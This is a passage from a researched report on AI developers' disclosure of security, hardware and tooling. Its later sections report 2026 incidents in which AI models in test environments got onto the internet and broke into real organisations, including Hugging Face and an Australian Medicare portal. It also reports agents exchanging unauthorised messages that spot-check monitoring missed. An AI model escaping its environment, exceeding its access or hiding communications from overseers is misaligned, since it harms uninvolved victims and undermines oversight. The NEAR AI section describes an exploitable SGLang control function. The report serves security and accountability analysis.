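The consultants did not review the phone apps or the AMD-based confidential computing platform on which the enclaves depend. They found that someone watching the timing of traffic through the relay might be able to identify users under certain conditions, but rated this hard to exploit. They also found ways to overload parts of the system, and a weakness in an open-source encryption library that might allow various attacks on the protocol. They rated the overall risk of both as low. Google replied that the traffic of its many users makes the timing attack difficult, and that it was working on the findings.

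NCC Group's main conclusion was that a rogue administrator should not be able to read users' data, but Google as an organisation could still decide to expose it. The consultants considered this unavoidable because Google designs and builds the chips that process the unencrypted requests. They knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to adopt.

The consultants had to take some of Google's claims on trust. To check that a crashing program would not save a copy of users' data, they watched by screen share as Google's staff deliberately crashed three programs. They could not confirm Google's statement that only those three handle raw user data. They also wrote that they had limited knowledge of Google's internal settings, so they could judge whether its access rules looked reasonable but not whether they were complete.

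NCC Group gave Google the details in private reports and published a 26-page summary. The summary identifies the exact version of the open-source library and names several internal systems, including Borg Prime, which authorises every server in the service. It refers to another access system only as a "Set of ACLed Administration commands", apparently in place of an internal name, and readers lose very little from the substitution.

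At the time of the review, Google published fingerprints of its server programs but not the programs themselves. An outsider could discover that Google had changed a program, but not what the change did. Google said it planned to let experts inspect more of the system and to extend its bug bounty to cover it. Paid reviewers who see a proprietary system's private details can probably scrutinize it better than volunteers who see only fingerprints. But because the review covered the system only as it stood that summer, a bounty is also useful, since it can keep people looking for flaws for years.

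### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI sells private inference on open models. It publishes the service's code, dependencies and deployment settings so that anyone can check what is running, but an attacker still gained access in November 2026.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributed the breach to a flaw in SGLang, an open-source engine for serving models, which let the attacker run code on one server and move to other systems. Miller worked out more from the public files. SGLang has a control function for updating a model's weights that can turn incoming data into running code, so operators should protect it with an administrator's password, which NEAR AI had never set. The company's proxy, a program that filters requests from outside, should still have blocked the attacker, but a second flaw in the proxy let a request through.

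The attacker could have read any request that the server was processing on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded names, email addresses and some billing information for about 100 users of an older chat product, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened the chat product's stored conversations or uploaded files.

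Attestation let customers check that the server had loaded the published software, but it was not meant to stop this attack, which used a flaw in that software. An enclave protects data from the operator and the host machine, but this attacker was running code inside the enclave, where SGLang has to read each request to answer it. The signed record usually covers only what a machine loads as it starts, so it may not change when an intruder adds code later. The 18 agents were on an older system that did not use an enclave.

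Publishing the settings did bring a warning. Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing every software image NEAR AI released since July. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. Teemoon later acknowledged that its audits had not caught that one function could run code or that the proxy had a hole.

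An attacker could have read the same files. It is not known whether this one did, and probing might also have revealed the missing password. But NEAR AI had published a gap in its security controls, the kind of detail most useful to an attacker. Publication also brought a partial warning at least five weeks before the breach, yet the password was still missing when the attacker arrived. If NEAR AI had kept the settings private without fixing them, it would still have had the flaw but would not have received the warning. Publishing live settings makes sense only if the operator has someone who reads the resulting reviews and acts on them quickly.

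The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that NEAR AI had not disclosed the catalogue number of the flaw used in the attack, which versions of SGLang were affected, or whether the project had released a fix. NEAR AI had reported the flaw to the project, and withholding these details briefly would have protected other operators if no fix was ready, but the company did not give that reason. Operators who did not know which versions were affected could not easily tell whether they were at risk.

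Its report also did not mention the missing password or the proxy flaw. Security is a poor explanation for that omission, since NEAR AI's public files revealed both. Those files let Miller correct the impression that SGLang alone was to blame, which would have been much harder with a closed service.

The records of NEAR AI and Phala show that publishing code and using enclaves cannot make up for basic mistakes in running the servers. They do not show that private inference is less secure than ordinary inference, because two breaches are a very small sample and both companies attract unusual scrutiny.

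### A public design for a highly secure data centre

An organisation can also publish a general architecture without revealing how any particular site uses it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design for protecting trained models against the most capable states. The design aims for SL5, the level that RAND had judged unachievable two years earlier.

The design divides a data centre into strictly separated parts and connects some of them with data diodes, which are links whose hardware can send data in only one direction. For exchanges between the parts, RAND's researchers propose formally verified protocols, meaning protocols that have been mathematically proven to follow their specification. The researchers also give each component as few features as possible, since each extra feature is one more thing to attack.

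Knowing that a data diode exists does not help a thief send data through it backwards. The design should therefore still protect a site if an enemy has read it, as Kerckhoffs required. It would also heavily restrict the site, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects, not for ordinary commercial services.

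RAND said organisations could build such sites with existing technology and urged them to begin detailed design and prototyping. That work would produce most of the facts worth hiding, such as which supplier made each part, who holds the keys, where the cables enter the building and what triggers an alarm. A site's owner could keep these secret while telling the public that the site follows RAND's design.

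Other organisations have also decided that general designs are safe to discuss in public. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and is open to comments from anyone. Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) presented public slides on a method for planning a data centre that could withstand a hostile state.

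These publications are fairly good evidence that security specialists see little danger in releasing a general architecture. They are weaker evidence that a developer would lose nothing by doing the same. RAND and NIST were not describing their own data centres, whereas a developer that published a similar description would confirm which protections its site has and suggest which it lacks.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a framework for protecting valuable discoveries about how to build AI, advises organisations to limit where they store complete insights and to share them only with staff who need them. A rival can use a stolen insight immediately, but someone who reads about a data diode still has to get past it.

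### Component lists

A component list, or software bill of materials (SBOM), identifies the software parts in a product, usually with their versions. It is meant to help people find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Critics object that the same list helps attackers find the weakest part.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which led the government's early work on these lists, accepted in *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021) that attackers could use a list but argued that defenders gain far more. Attackers can already identify many components with their own tools, or try an exploit on every machine they can reach. The agency also pointed out that a company can make a list without publishing it and choose who receives it.

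This reply is convincing for software that thousands of organisations run. It is a weaker reason to publish a list for one developer's private cluster, because an internal list gives the developer nearly all the benefit.

In July 2026 CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), a notice from Croatia's computer emergency team, warned that a remote attacker could copy all of a model's weights from an SGLang server with no access keys configured. This flaw may be unrelated to the one used against NEAR AI. A developer with an up-to-date list of the software on its machines could find every machine running SGLang in minutes and check whether it had access keys configured. Without the list, the developer would have to search the machines while attackers were reading the same warning.

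An attacker would have learned less about NEAR AI from a list of its components than from its settings. The list would have included SGLang and its version, but not the fact that the administrator's password was missing. A developer can therefore publish a list of its main components while keeping its configuration private, but outside reviewers will then need another way to check the configuration.

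Component lists for AI systems can cover models and datasets as well as software. In 2025 cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries set out a shared vision for such lists, and SPDX, a widely used format, has included sections for models and datasets since 2024. These additions would help a customer discover, for example, that a product contains a model with a known backdoor. They also raise commercial objections, because a list of datasets may reveal how a developer trained its model.

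From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to keep a list of components covering at least the main dependencies, but it does not require them to make the list public. A developer could similarly publish the names of its main open-source components and give exact versions to the customers and reviewers who need them. In any public list, it should replace the names of internal packages with neutral labels as a precaution against dependency confusion.

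## What readers cannot check when hardware and tooling are withheld

When a developer withholds a detail, how much readers lose depends on what they are trying to do. Someone repeating a test needs to know the software and the number of attempts, while someone estimating a model's energy use needs neither. For most purposes, readers could manage with facts that would help an intruder very little.

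### How much companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), examined the main models of 13 companies and gave one point for each of 100 kinds of information disclosed. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including those on Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into reporting.

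Nine of the 100 points concern computing:

- the compute used in the final training run, and the total including experiments
- the length of the run
- the type and number of chips
- the company that provided them
- the energy, carbon emissions and water involved
- how the developer divides its computing among teams

A company could earn all nine without naming a building, a software version or an internal package. The provider's name is probably the most useful of these facts to an attacker, who could rent machines from that provider and explore its systems.

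The average score was 40.69, with three distinct groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

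According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing data, computing and other inputs. Business customers can ask for such information before they sign a contract. Fear of intruders does not explain the difference well. IBM may have less to fear from thieves because anyone can download its model's weights, but the same is true of Meta and Alibaba, which disclosed far less.

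The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling again, but these figures are not directly comparable. Much of the rise came from a change in method that let companies add new information in their reports. In 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, the researchers revised the criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

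Some companies' scores still fell sharply. Meta went from 60 to 31, Mistral lost 37 points and OpenAI lost 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Such totals seem unlikely to have become more useful to intruders within a year.

### Hardware disclosure on Hugging Face

The Index covers only a few large companies. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader sample, the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of early May 2026. They searched each model's description, code and any linked paper for signs of the chips used in training, and had an AI model judge the weaker signs.

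They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or about 41%, and no sign of any chip for at least 40%. For comparison, they cite the research group Epoch AI, whose database of notable models records the training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Some of those entries come from outside reporting, so developers themselves disclosed the hardware for an even smaller share.

The Hugging Face figures may overstate disclosure because Ríos and colleagues counted a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence. Developers may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. Ríos and colleagues may also have missed some disclosures, since a few developers named their chips only in Chinese-language announcements.

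Nvidia was the most common supplier among both American and Chinese developers that named their chips. Chinese developers used a wider mix of chips, including Huawei's Ascend, but often didn't say so in their technical documents. Ríos and colleagues found Ascend in the training documentation of only one prominent laboratory, Zhipu. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but its model cards and technical reports do not mention Huawei. American companies could be just as vague. As of June, OpenAI and Anthropic had been publicly linked to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither company had said which chips trained which model.

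This comparison covers the chips that developers named and gives no separate disclosure rate for each country, so it does not show whether either country's developers are more open. Developers in the two countries may also have different reasons for withholding details. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and some Chinese companies have reportedly obtained them illegally. A company that had done so would have a strong legal reason to withhold its hardware details, regardless of any concern about hackers.

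### Repeating and comparing test results

A model's test score depends partly on the machines and software that run it. Ríos and colleagues cite an experiment in which Epoch AI tested one open model, GLM-4.6, through several companies' services. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four answer choices each, ranged from roughly 0% to 85% across services. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score near zero suggests that one service was failing to return usable answers. The chips probably explain little of the gap.

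Other work suggests that hardware has a smaller but noticeable effect. One study cited by Ríos and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, partly because of the chips. Changing only the serving software can also alter results. So if a developer reports a score of 70% and an outsider gets 64%, the outsider cannot tell whether the developer exaggerated or used a different setup.

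If a report withholds the computing budget, readers cannot tell how much of a model's score comes from repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If it gets ten attempts and a checker accepts any correct answer, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Two developers could report 20% and 89% for equally good models, and readers who didn't know the number of attempts would think one was far better.

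To make a result repeatable, a developer would need to publish:

- the test code and prompts
- the number of attempts and the limit on tokens
- the chip family and the numerical precision
- the serving engine and its release

Only the last of these is much use to an intruder. The developer could run its published tests on a separate machine, or name the release only after updating its other systems. It may also need to keep some questions private so that the test stays valid.

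Even with hardware details, a reader could reproduce a test score exactly and still not know whether the answers were in the model's training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Checking compute against legal thresholds

Some laws impose extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers). California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Bommasani and colleagues described such thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and recommended that governments be able to revise both the numbers and the measures.

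Outsiders can sometimes tell that a model is well over a compute threshold. OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Assuming each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the cluster would have passed the European threshold in about 28 hours and the Californian one in less than 12 days. A small model can be just as easy to classify. In 2024, AI21 Labs published a figure of 6 × 10²³ operations, about one-seventeenth of the European threshold.

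Models near a threshold are harder to judge. Suppose an outsider estimates a model's training compute at 5 × 10²⁵ operations but could be off by a factor of three either way. The true figure could be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, so the outsider cannot tell whether California's threshold applies. The developer of such a model also has the most to gain from staying silent, because publishing a precise number might subject it to new legal duties.

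Wan and colleagues treat the final training run and the total including experiments as separate disclosures. A developer might be below a threshold on the first count and above it on the second, so a number published without the counting method could mislead readers.

A statement of which compute thresholds a model has passed and which activities the developer counted could be enough for the public. It would not reveal the exact compute or the number of chips. Someone with access to the developer's records would still need to check the statement, but the records could stay private. OpenAI withheld even the compute total from its GPT-4 report, so readers could not use the report to compare the model's compute with a threshold.

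### Estimating energy, carbon and water

The number of chips gives only a rough idea of how much energy a training run used. An outsider also needs to know how long the run lasted and how much power the machines and their cooling drew. A building permit may show how much electricity a site can use, but not how the developer divided it between training several models and answering customers' requests.

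Developers can disclose estimates of their energy use and carbon emissions, but these can be uncertain, as the 2024 figures from AI21 Labs show. The company estimated that it had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, the upper figure being about a third higher than the lower. Its estimate of carbon emissions ranged from 2 to 300 tonnes, a 150-fold difference. The most likely reason for the wider range is uncertainty about the source of the electricity, since a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant causes far more emissions than one from a wind farm.

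Water use varies for similar reasons. As an invented example, suppose a training run used 100 million kilowatt-hours, and data centres of its kind used between 0.2 and 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The run would have used between 20 million and 200 million litres. Readers cannot narrow that range from the energy figure alone, so they need the developer's own measurement of water as well as energy.

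A developer may have a commercial reason to withhold its energy use. Dividing AI21 Labs' reported compute by its energy use gives roughly 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. A competitor that knew this ratio for similar chips could estimate another model's training compute from its energy use, while an intruder would learn almost nothing from the energy figure.

Publishing annual energy and water totals for each region would avoid most of this problem, because the totals would combine many training runs and customer requests, so competitors could not easily isolate one model. People concerned about local water supplies would still learn how much the company uses in their region, and they do not need to know which building holds the training cluster. Comparing the efficiency of particular models would still require separate figures for each one.

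### Judging the quality of security

When a developer withholds details of its security, readers don't have the evidence they need to tell whether its defences are excellent or almost nonexistent. An attacker may also know more about the weaknesses than the customers who depend on the system.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

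Anthropic objected that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not verify the story. News accounts of the rating do not cite a published assessment or list the measures that either company lacked. This makes the rating hard to interpret, because a company could fall short of SL3 by missing one measure or many.

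Anthropic's own statements make the general conclusion more believable. According to Faisal, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. As in February, it left sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods out of scope. It also said no leading developer met the necessary standard. Anthropic thus told the public roughly how strong its defences were without identifying the gaps. A separate analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, judged leading AI companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3.

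A security rating also needs a date, because attackers' methods change. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how a method of running attacks largely with AI had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, ten months after the company documented it in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. Defences that could stop most criminals in 2024 may not stop criminals who use AI this way.

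Critics object that secrecy can hide weakness, and recent incidents partly support them. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). At Anthropic, a few workers at outside contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models they were not meant to use. The opening lasted several weeks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, but the company found out only from an outside tip.

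Both incidents show that a company can have serious weaknesses that its own staff have not found and its customers cannot see, though neither proves that publishing more would have prevented the problem. Companies may also have too little incentive to look for these weaknesses. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that better protection would mean isolating systems and restricting employees' access, which could slow the development of new models. If outsiders cannot compare companies' defences, a company that accepts slower development in exchange for better protection gets little credit for it.

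AI companies still have good reasons not to publish a list of gaps. Foreign spies are interested in these companies, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the companies have recruited former intelligence staff in response. This hiring suggests that they take the threat seriously, but customers cannot tell from it whether the defences work.

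Customers could learn a good deal if the developer disclosed which attackers its defences should stop, when the defences were last tested, who tested them and with what access, and how many measures at the intended level are still missing. The developer could also disclose how quickly it usually repairs serious flaws. None of this would show an intruder where a particular gap is. A company can earn the Index's point for describing measures against model theft even if those measures are weak, so a high transparency score is no substitute for an independent test.

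Readers cannot tell what a report leaves out, even when it seems frank. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by thezvi, praised the August report for revealing much that Anthropic did not have to disclose. That praise depended on assuming that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which only someone with private access could confirm.

### Whether openness has led to attacks

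If disclosing hardware and tooling were very dangerous, developers that disclose more might suffer more attacks. IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81 points on the Index, would be better tests of this idea than DeepSeek, a common example of an open developer. DeepSeek publishes model weights, but the Index places it with Meta and Alibaba in a group of open developers that averaged 30 points, below the average for all companies.

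No case described so far shows an attacker breaking into one of these developers by using its published chip type, chip count or training compute. This is weak evidence that publishing these details is safe, because investigators rarely know what an attacker read beforehand and MITRE did not design its catalogue to compare open developers with closed ones. CNAS (2026), an American research organisation, found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. That weakness is in how the models behave and would exist whether or not DeepSeek named its chips.

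The attacker who imitated a PyTorch component relied on a published name, and the NEAR AI intruder may have read the company's published settings. Because both cases involve exact names or settings, they give little reason to withhold an energy total or the number of chips.

Comparing breach rates would be difficult even with good records. Suppose ten open developers each had a 20% chance of a serious breach in a year, and that disclosure raised this to 22%. The expected number of breaches would rise from 2 to 2.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If open developers did suffer fewer thefts, this might be because thieves have less reason to break into a company for weights they can download.

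### What private access can repair

Tiered access lets a reviewer check details that would be risky to publish. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris and a co-author circulated an unredacted data centre security report inside the White House in 2025 and prepared a redacted version for the public. The public learned that cheap attacks could disable leading sites for months and that some sites might be impossible to secure properly after construction, while officials could also see the details. This division was sensible for weaknesses that owners cannot quickly repair.

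Private access repairs some losses much better than others:

| What readers want to check | What a private reviewer can settle | What the public may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | Whether the score is correct on the original setup | A way to run the same test on other models |
| A compute threshold | Whether the records support the developer's count | Very little, if the reviewer publishes the answer |
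| Energy and water | Whether the totals match bills and meter readings | A basis for comparison, unless the totals are public |
| Security | Whether the controls exist and work | The exact settings, which most readers do not need |

Reproducibility suffers most under tiered access, because its value comes partly from letting many people try to reproduce a result. A single reviewer can confirm a score but may overlook a mistake that another researcher would notice. Environmental totals also need to be public, since residents and customers cannot use figures that only a regulator has seen. The case for keeping details private is clearest for security settings, provided that the reviewer can publish an honest overall judgement.

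Large customers may be able to demand an audit before they buy, but ordinary users have to rely on what others publish. Private arrangements between companies and governments can also exclude other people with a legitimate interest. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret work on safety measures in August 2026, while lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

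Voluntary access may also be temporary. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The institute was still publishing tests of both companies' models in December, but the reports showed how much its work depends on the companies' cooperation. A reviewer that can lose access by publishing an unwelcome conclusion cannot easily reassure the public.

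## Incident reports in which the tooling was part of the failure

Withholding details of the tooling is hardest to justify when the tooling caused the harm. Other organisations may be running the same faulty setup, and they cannot check for a fault that nobody has described to them. In several incidents in 2026, AI models got onto the internet from test environments and broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests.

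In these incidents the test environment endangered strangers, whereas the usual worry about publishing an account is that an intruder will use it to break in. Disclosing that the test machines had an internet connection they should not have had would help an intruder very little, but it would let every other tester check for the same fault.

### The Irregular test environments

Irregular is a security company that tests unreleased models for AI developers. In one of its exercises, a model had to get into the network of a fictional company. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. The fictional company also happened to share its name with a real one, and a few models attacked the real one. The companies involved disclosed this gradually:

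| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a separate incident |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its own test records, stopped its hacking tests and found three break-ins |
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the victims |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI, and told Google at about the same time |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
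| 4 August | OpenAI published its account |
| By 6 August | Meta confirmed a similar incident |
| 7 August | Irregular declined to say whether other customers were affected |
| 14 August | Irregular published its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirmed three break-ins from May |
| 3 November | Irregular's chief executive explained the fault more plainly |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. OpenAI (2026) published a shorter account of one affected website. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

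OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all called the fault a misconfiguration, but Anthropic also described a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reported that an unnamed source told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access.

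Whether the cause was a wrong setting or a misunderstanding matters to anyone else who runs such tests. A tester can find a wrong setting by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, but this check may not reveal a misunderstanding, because each side may see the open connection and assume the other wanted it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which CyberScoop noted was unsigned, contained several facts that other testers could use. Irregular's staff had checked the fictional name against existing companies and websites but missed the little-known real one. Irregular recommended repeating this check before every run, since people constantly register new web addresses. It also said that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It added that ordinary monitoring tools are of limited use because they flag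 most of a model's legitimate actions in a hacking test.

Spot checks easily miss events this rare. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. A random 1% sample of its 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A tester who knew the real company's name could instead search every transcript for it.

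Publishing the company's name would have been a mistake because its site, according to Irregular, lacked several common protections. The best solution was to share the name privately with Irregular's customers.

### What Irregular declined to say

On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson had said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins. When asked, Irregular also did not say whether it was investigating further incidents.

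A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, although IT Pro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. When Google confirmed its incidents in September, Irregular said they involved the same problem and that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Irregular therefore already knew that Google was affected when it implied that every affected customer had commented. It may have meant only the customers that planned to comment, but readers could not have known that.

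According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Irregular cited its unfinished investigation and its customers' own disclosure processes, while Google had thought the incidents did not require public disclosure. Neither company gave security as its reason, and it would have been a weak one, since Irregular says it fixed the fault before 30 July.

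Google's silence probably did little direct harm, because the company contacted the affected companies and Irregular had repaired the environment. But for seven weeks the public did not know that a fourth major developer was involved.

EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected this the same day. Irregular could have published that explanation in August at no risk to anyone's systems.

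### The questions Anthropic left unanswered

On 10 August, 22 members of Congress wrote to Anthropic asking it to release its logs and answer 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied two weeks later. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed what was missing. The table adds a judgement of whether each answer would help an attacker.

| What Casar said Anthropic had not fully answered | Would a public answer help an attacker? |
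|---|---|
| Which internal systems a compromised model could reach | Yes, as a partial map of the network |
| How often models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, and whom Anthropic told | Very little |
| Which dates, models and tests the 141,006 runs covered, and whether there were other incidents | Very little |
| Whether anyone had warned Anthropic of the risk | Very little |
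| The models' instructions and recorded reasoning | Possibly, if they identified a victim |
| How a model tried to obtain money, and how close it came | The method might, but the outcome would not |
| When staff must report incidents to leadership, victims and governments | Very little |
| What Anthropic still did not know about each incident | Only if it exposed an unrepaired weakness |
| Whether anyone noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who reviewed the network logs | Very little |

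Casar also wanted Anthropic to guarantee that such incidents would not recur, and to say whether it would pursue self-improving AI before it could give that guarantee. Both requests are for commitments, so the security reasons for withholding technical details don't apply to them.

The question about internal systems is the only factual one that Anthropic has a strong security reason not to answer publicly, and it could answer that one privately. Anthropic had said it was holding back most transcripts to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason to remove names and passwords from a log, but not to withhold a count of incidents.

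One of Anthropic's main reassurances was that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the attacks. Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could check this without the missing logs. Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts for an independent review, which could settle the question without exposing the victims.

### What defenders learned from the Hugging Face incident

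According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not realise that their models had escaped a test environment a second time until Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) mentions further accounts by METR, the nonprofit Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

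Outside defenders could do much more with OpenAI's disclosures than with the accounts of Irregular's environment. OpenAI disclosed that in late May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and using the internet. A security alert on 27 June flagged related activity, but staff let the evaluation continue, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Another developer could treat the same signs as a reason to stop a test. OpenAI also named the package-management system in which the agents left messages, so other companies that use it know where to look.

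*Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by thezvi, quotes Hugging Face's explanation of which records it combined to retrace the agents' actions. Other organisations can learn from this explanation which logs they would need to keep.

These accounts still had gaps. Casar complained that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They therefore could not study the agents' messages in May or the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI had also not fully explained what happened to the credentials and data that the agents took. This last gap matters most to possible victims, who need to know that a password was stolen before they can replace it.

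OpenAI's first notice in July lacked most of the later detail, but it prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later. That search uncovered the fault at Irregular and led to the warnings to other developers. A private warning to users of the software that OpenAI's models had exploited might never have prompted the search, since Anthropic's models had got online through a different fault.

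### The late warning about Medicare

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

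The flaw therefore went unreported for up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach and for at least 29 days afterwards. At the 1% daily chance of rediscovery assumed earlier for disclosure deadlines, the chance of rediscovery during those 29 days alone would have been 25%.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agency a detailed account. It later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Its five-paragraph email identified an affected page, summarised the flaw and what the agent had accessed, and offered a briefing. The agency's staff began checking it on a Monday and confirmed the flaw the next day. OpenAI could probably have sent something almost as useful in August instead of waiting.

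Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

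The case also shows how vague wording can hide an urgent fact. In a footnote to its reply to Casar on 31 August, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but Casar said the company declined to describe them or say how many there were. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than two weeks, while Australia still did not know. Those activities may have included the breach, but no Australian official could have recognised it from the footnote.

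### Early detail or delay

The argument for publishing details early is strongest when victims do not know they have been affected. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the break-in, and a victim in that position does not know to change its passwords or look for other intruders. Other users of a faulty test environment also need to learn of the fault quickly, because they may be about to run it again.

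The main security reason for delaying publication is that a flaw may still be unfixed. If OpenAI had published its findings about the Medicare portal in August without warning the agency, it would have invited attacks on the portal. Anthropic handled a similar problem sensibly in its account of 31 August. It disclosed that models had used configuration mistakes in its internal test environments, none of which had led to a compromise outside those environments, but did not describe the mistakes because it was still fixing them.

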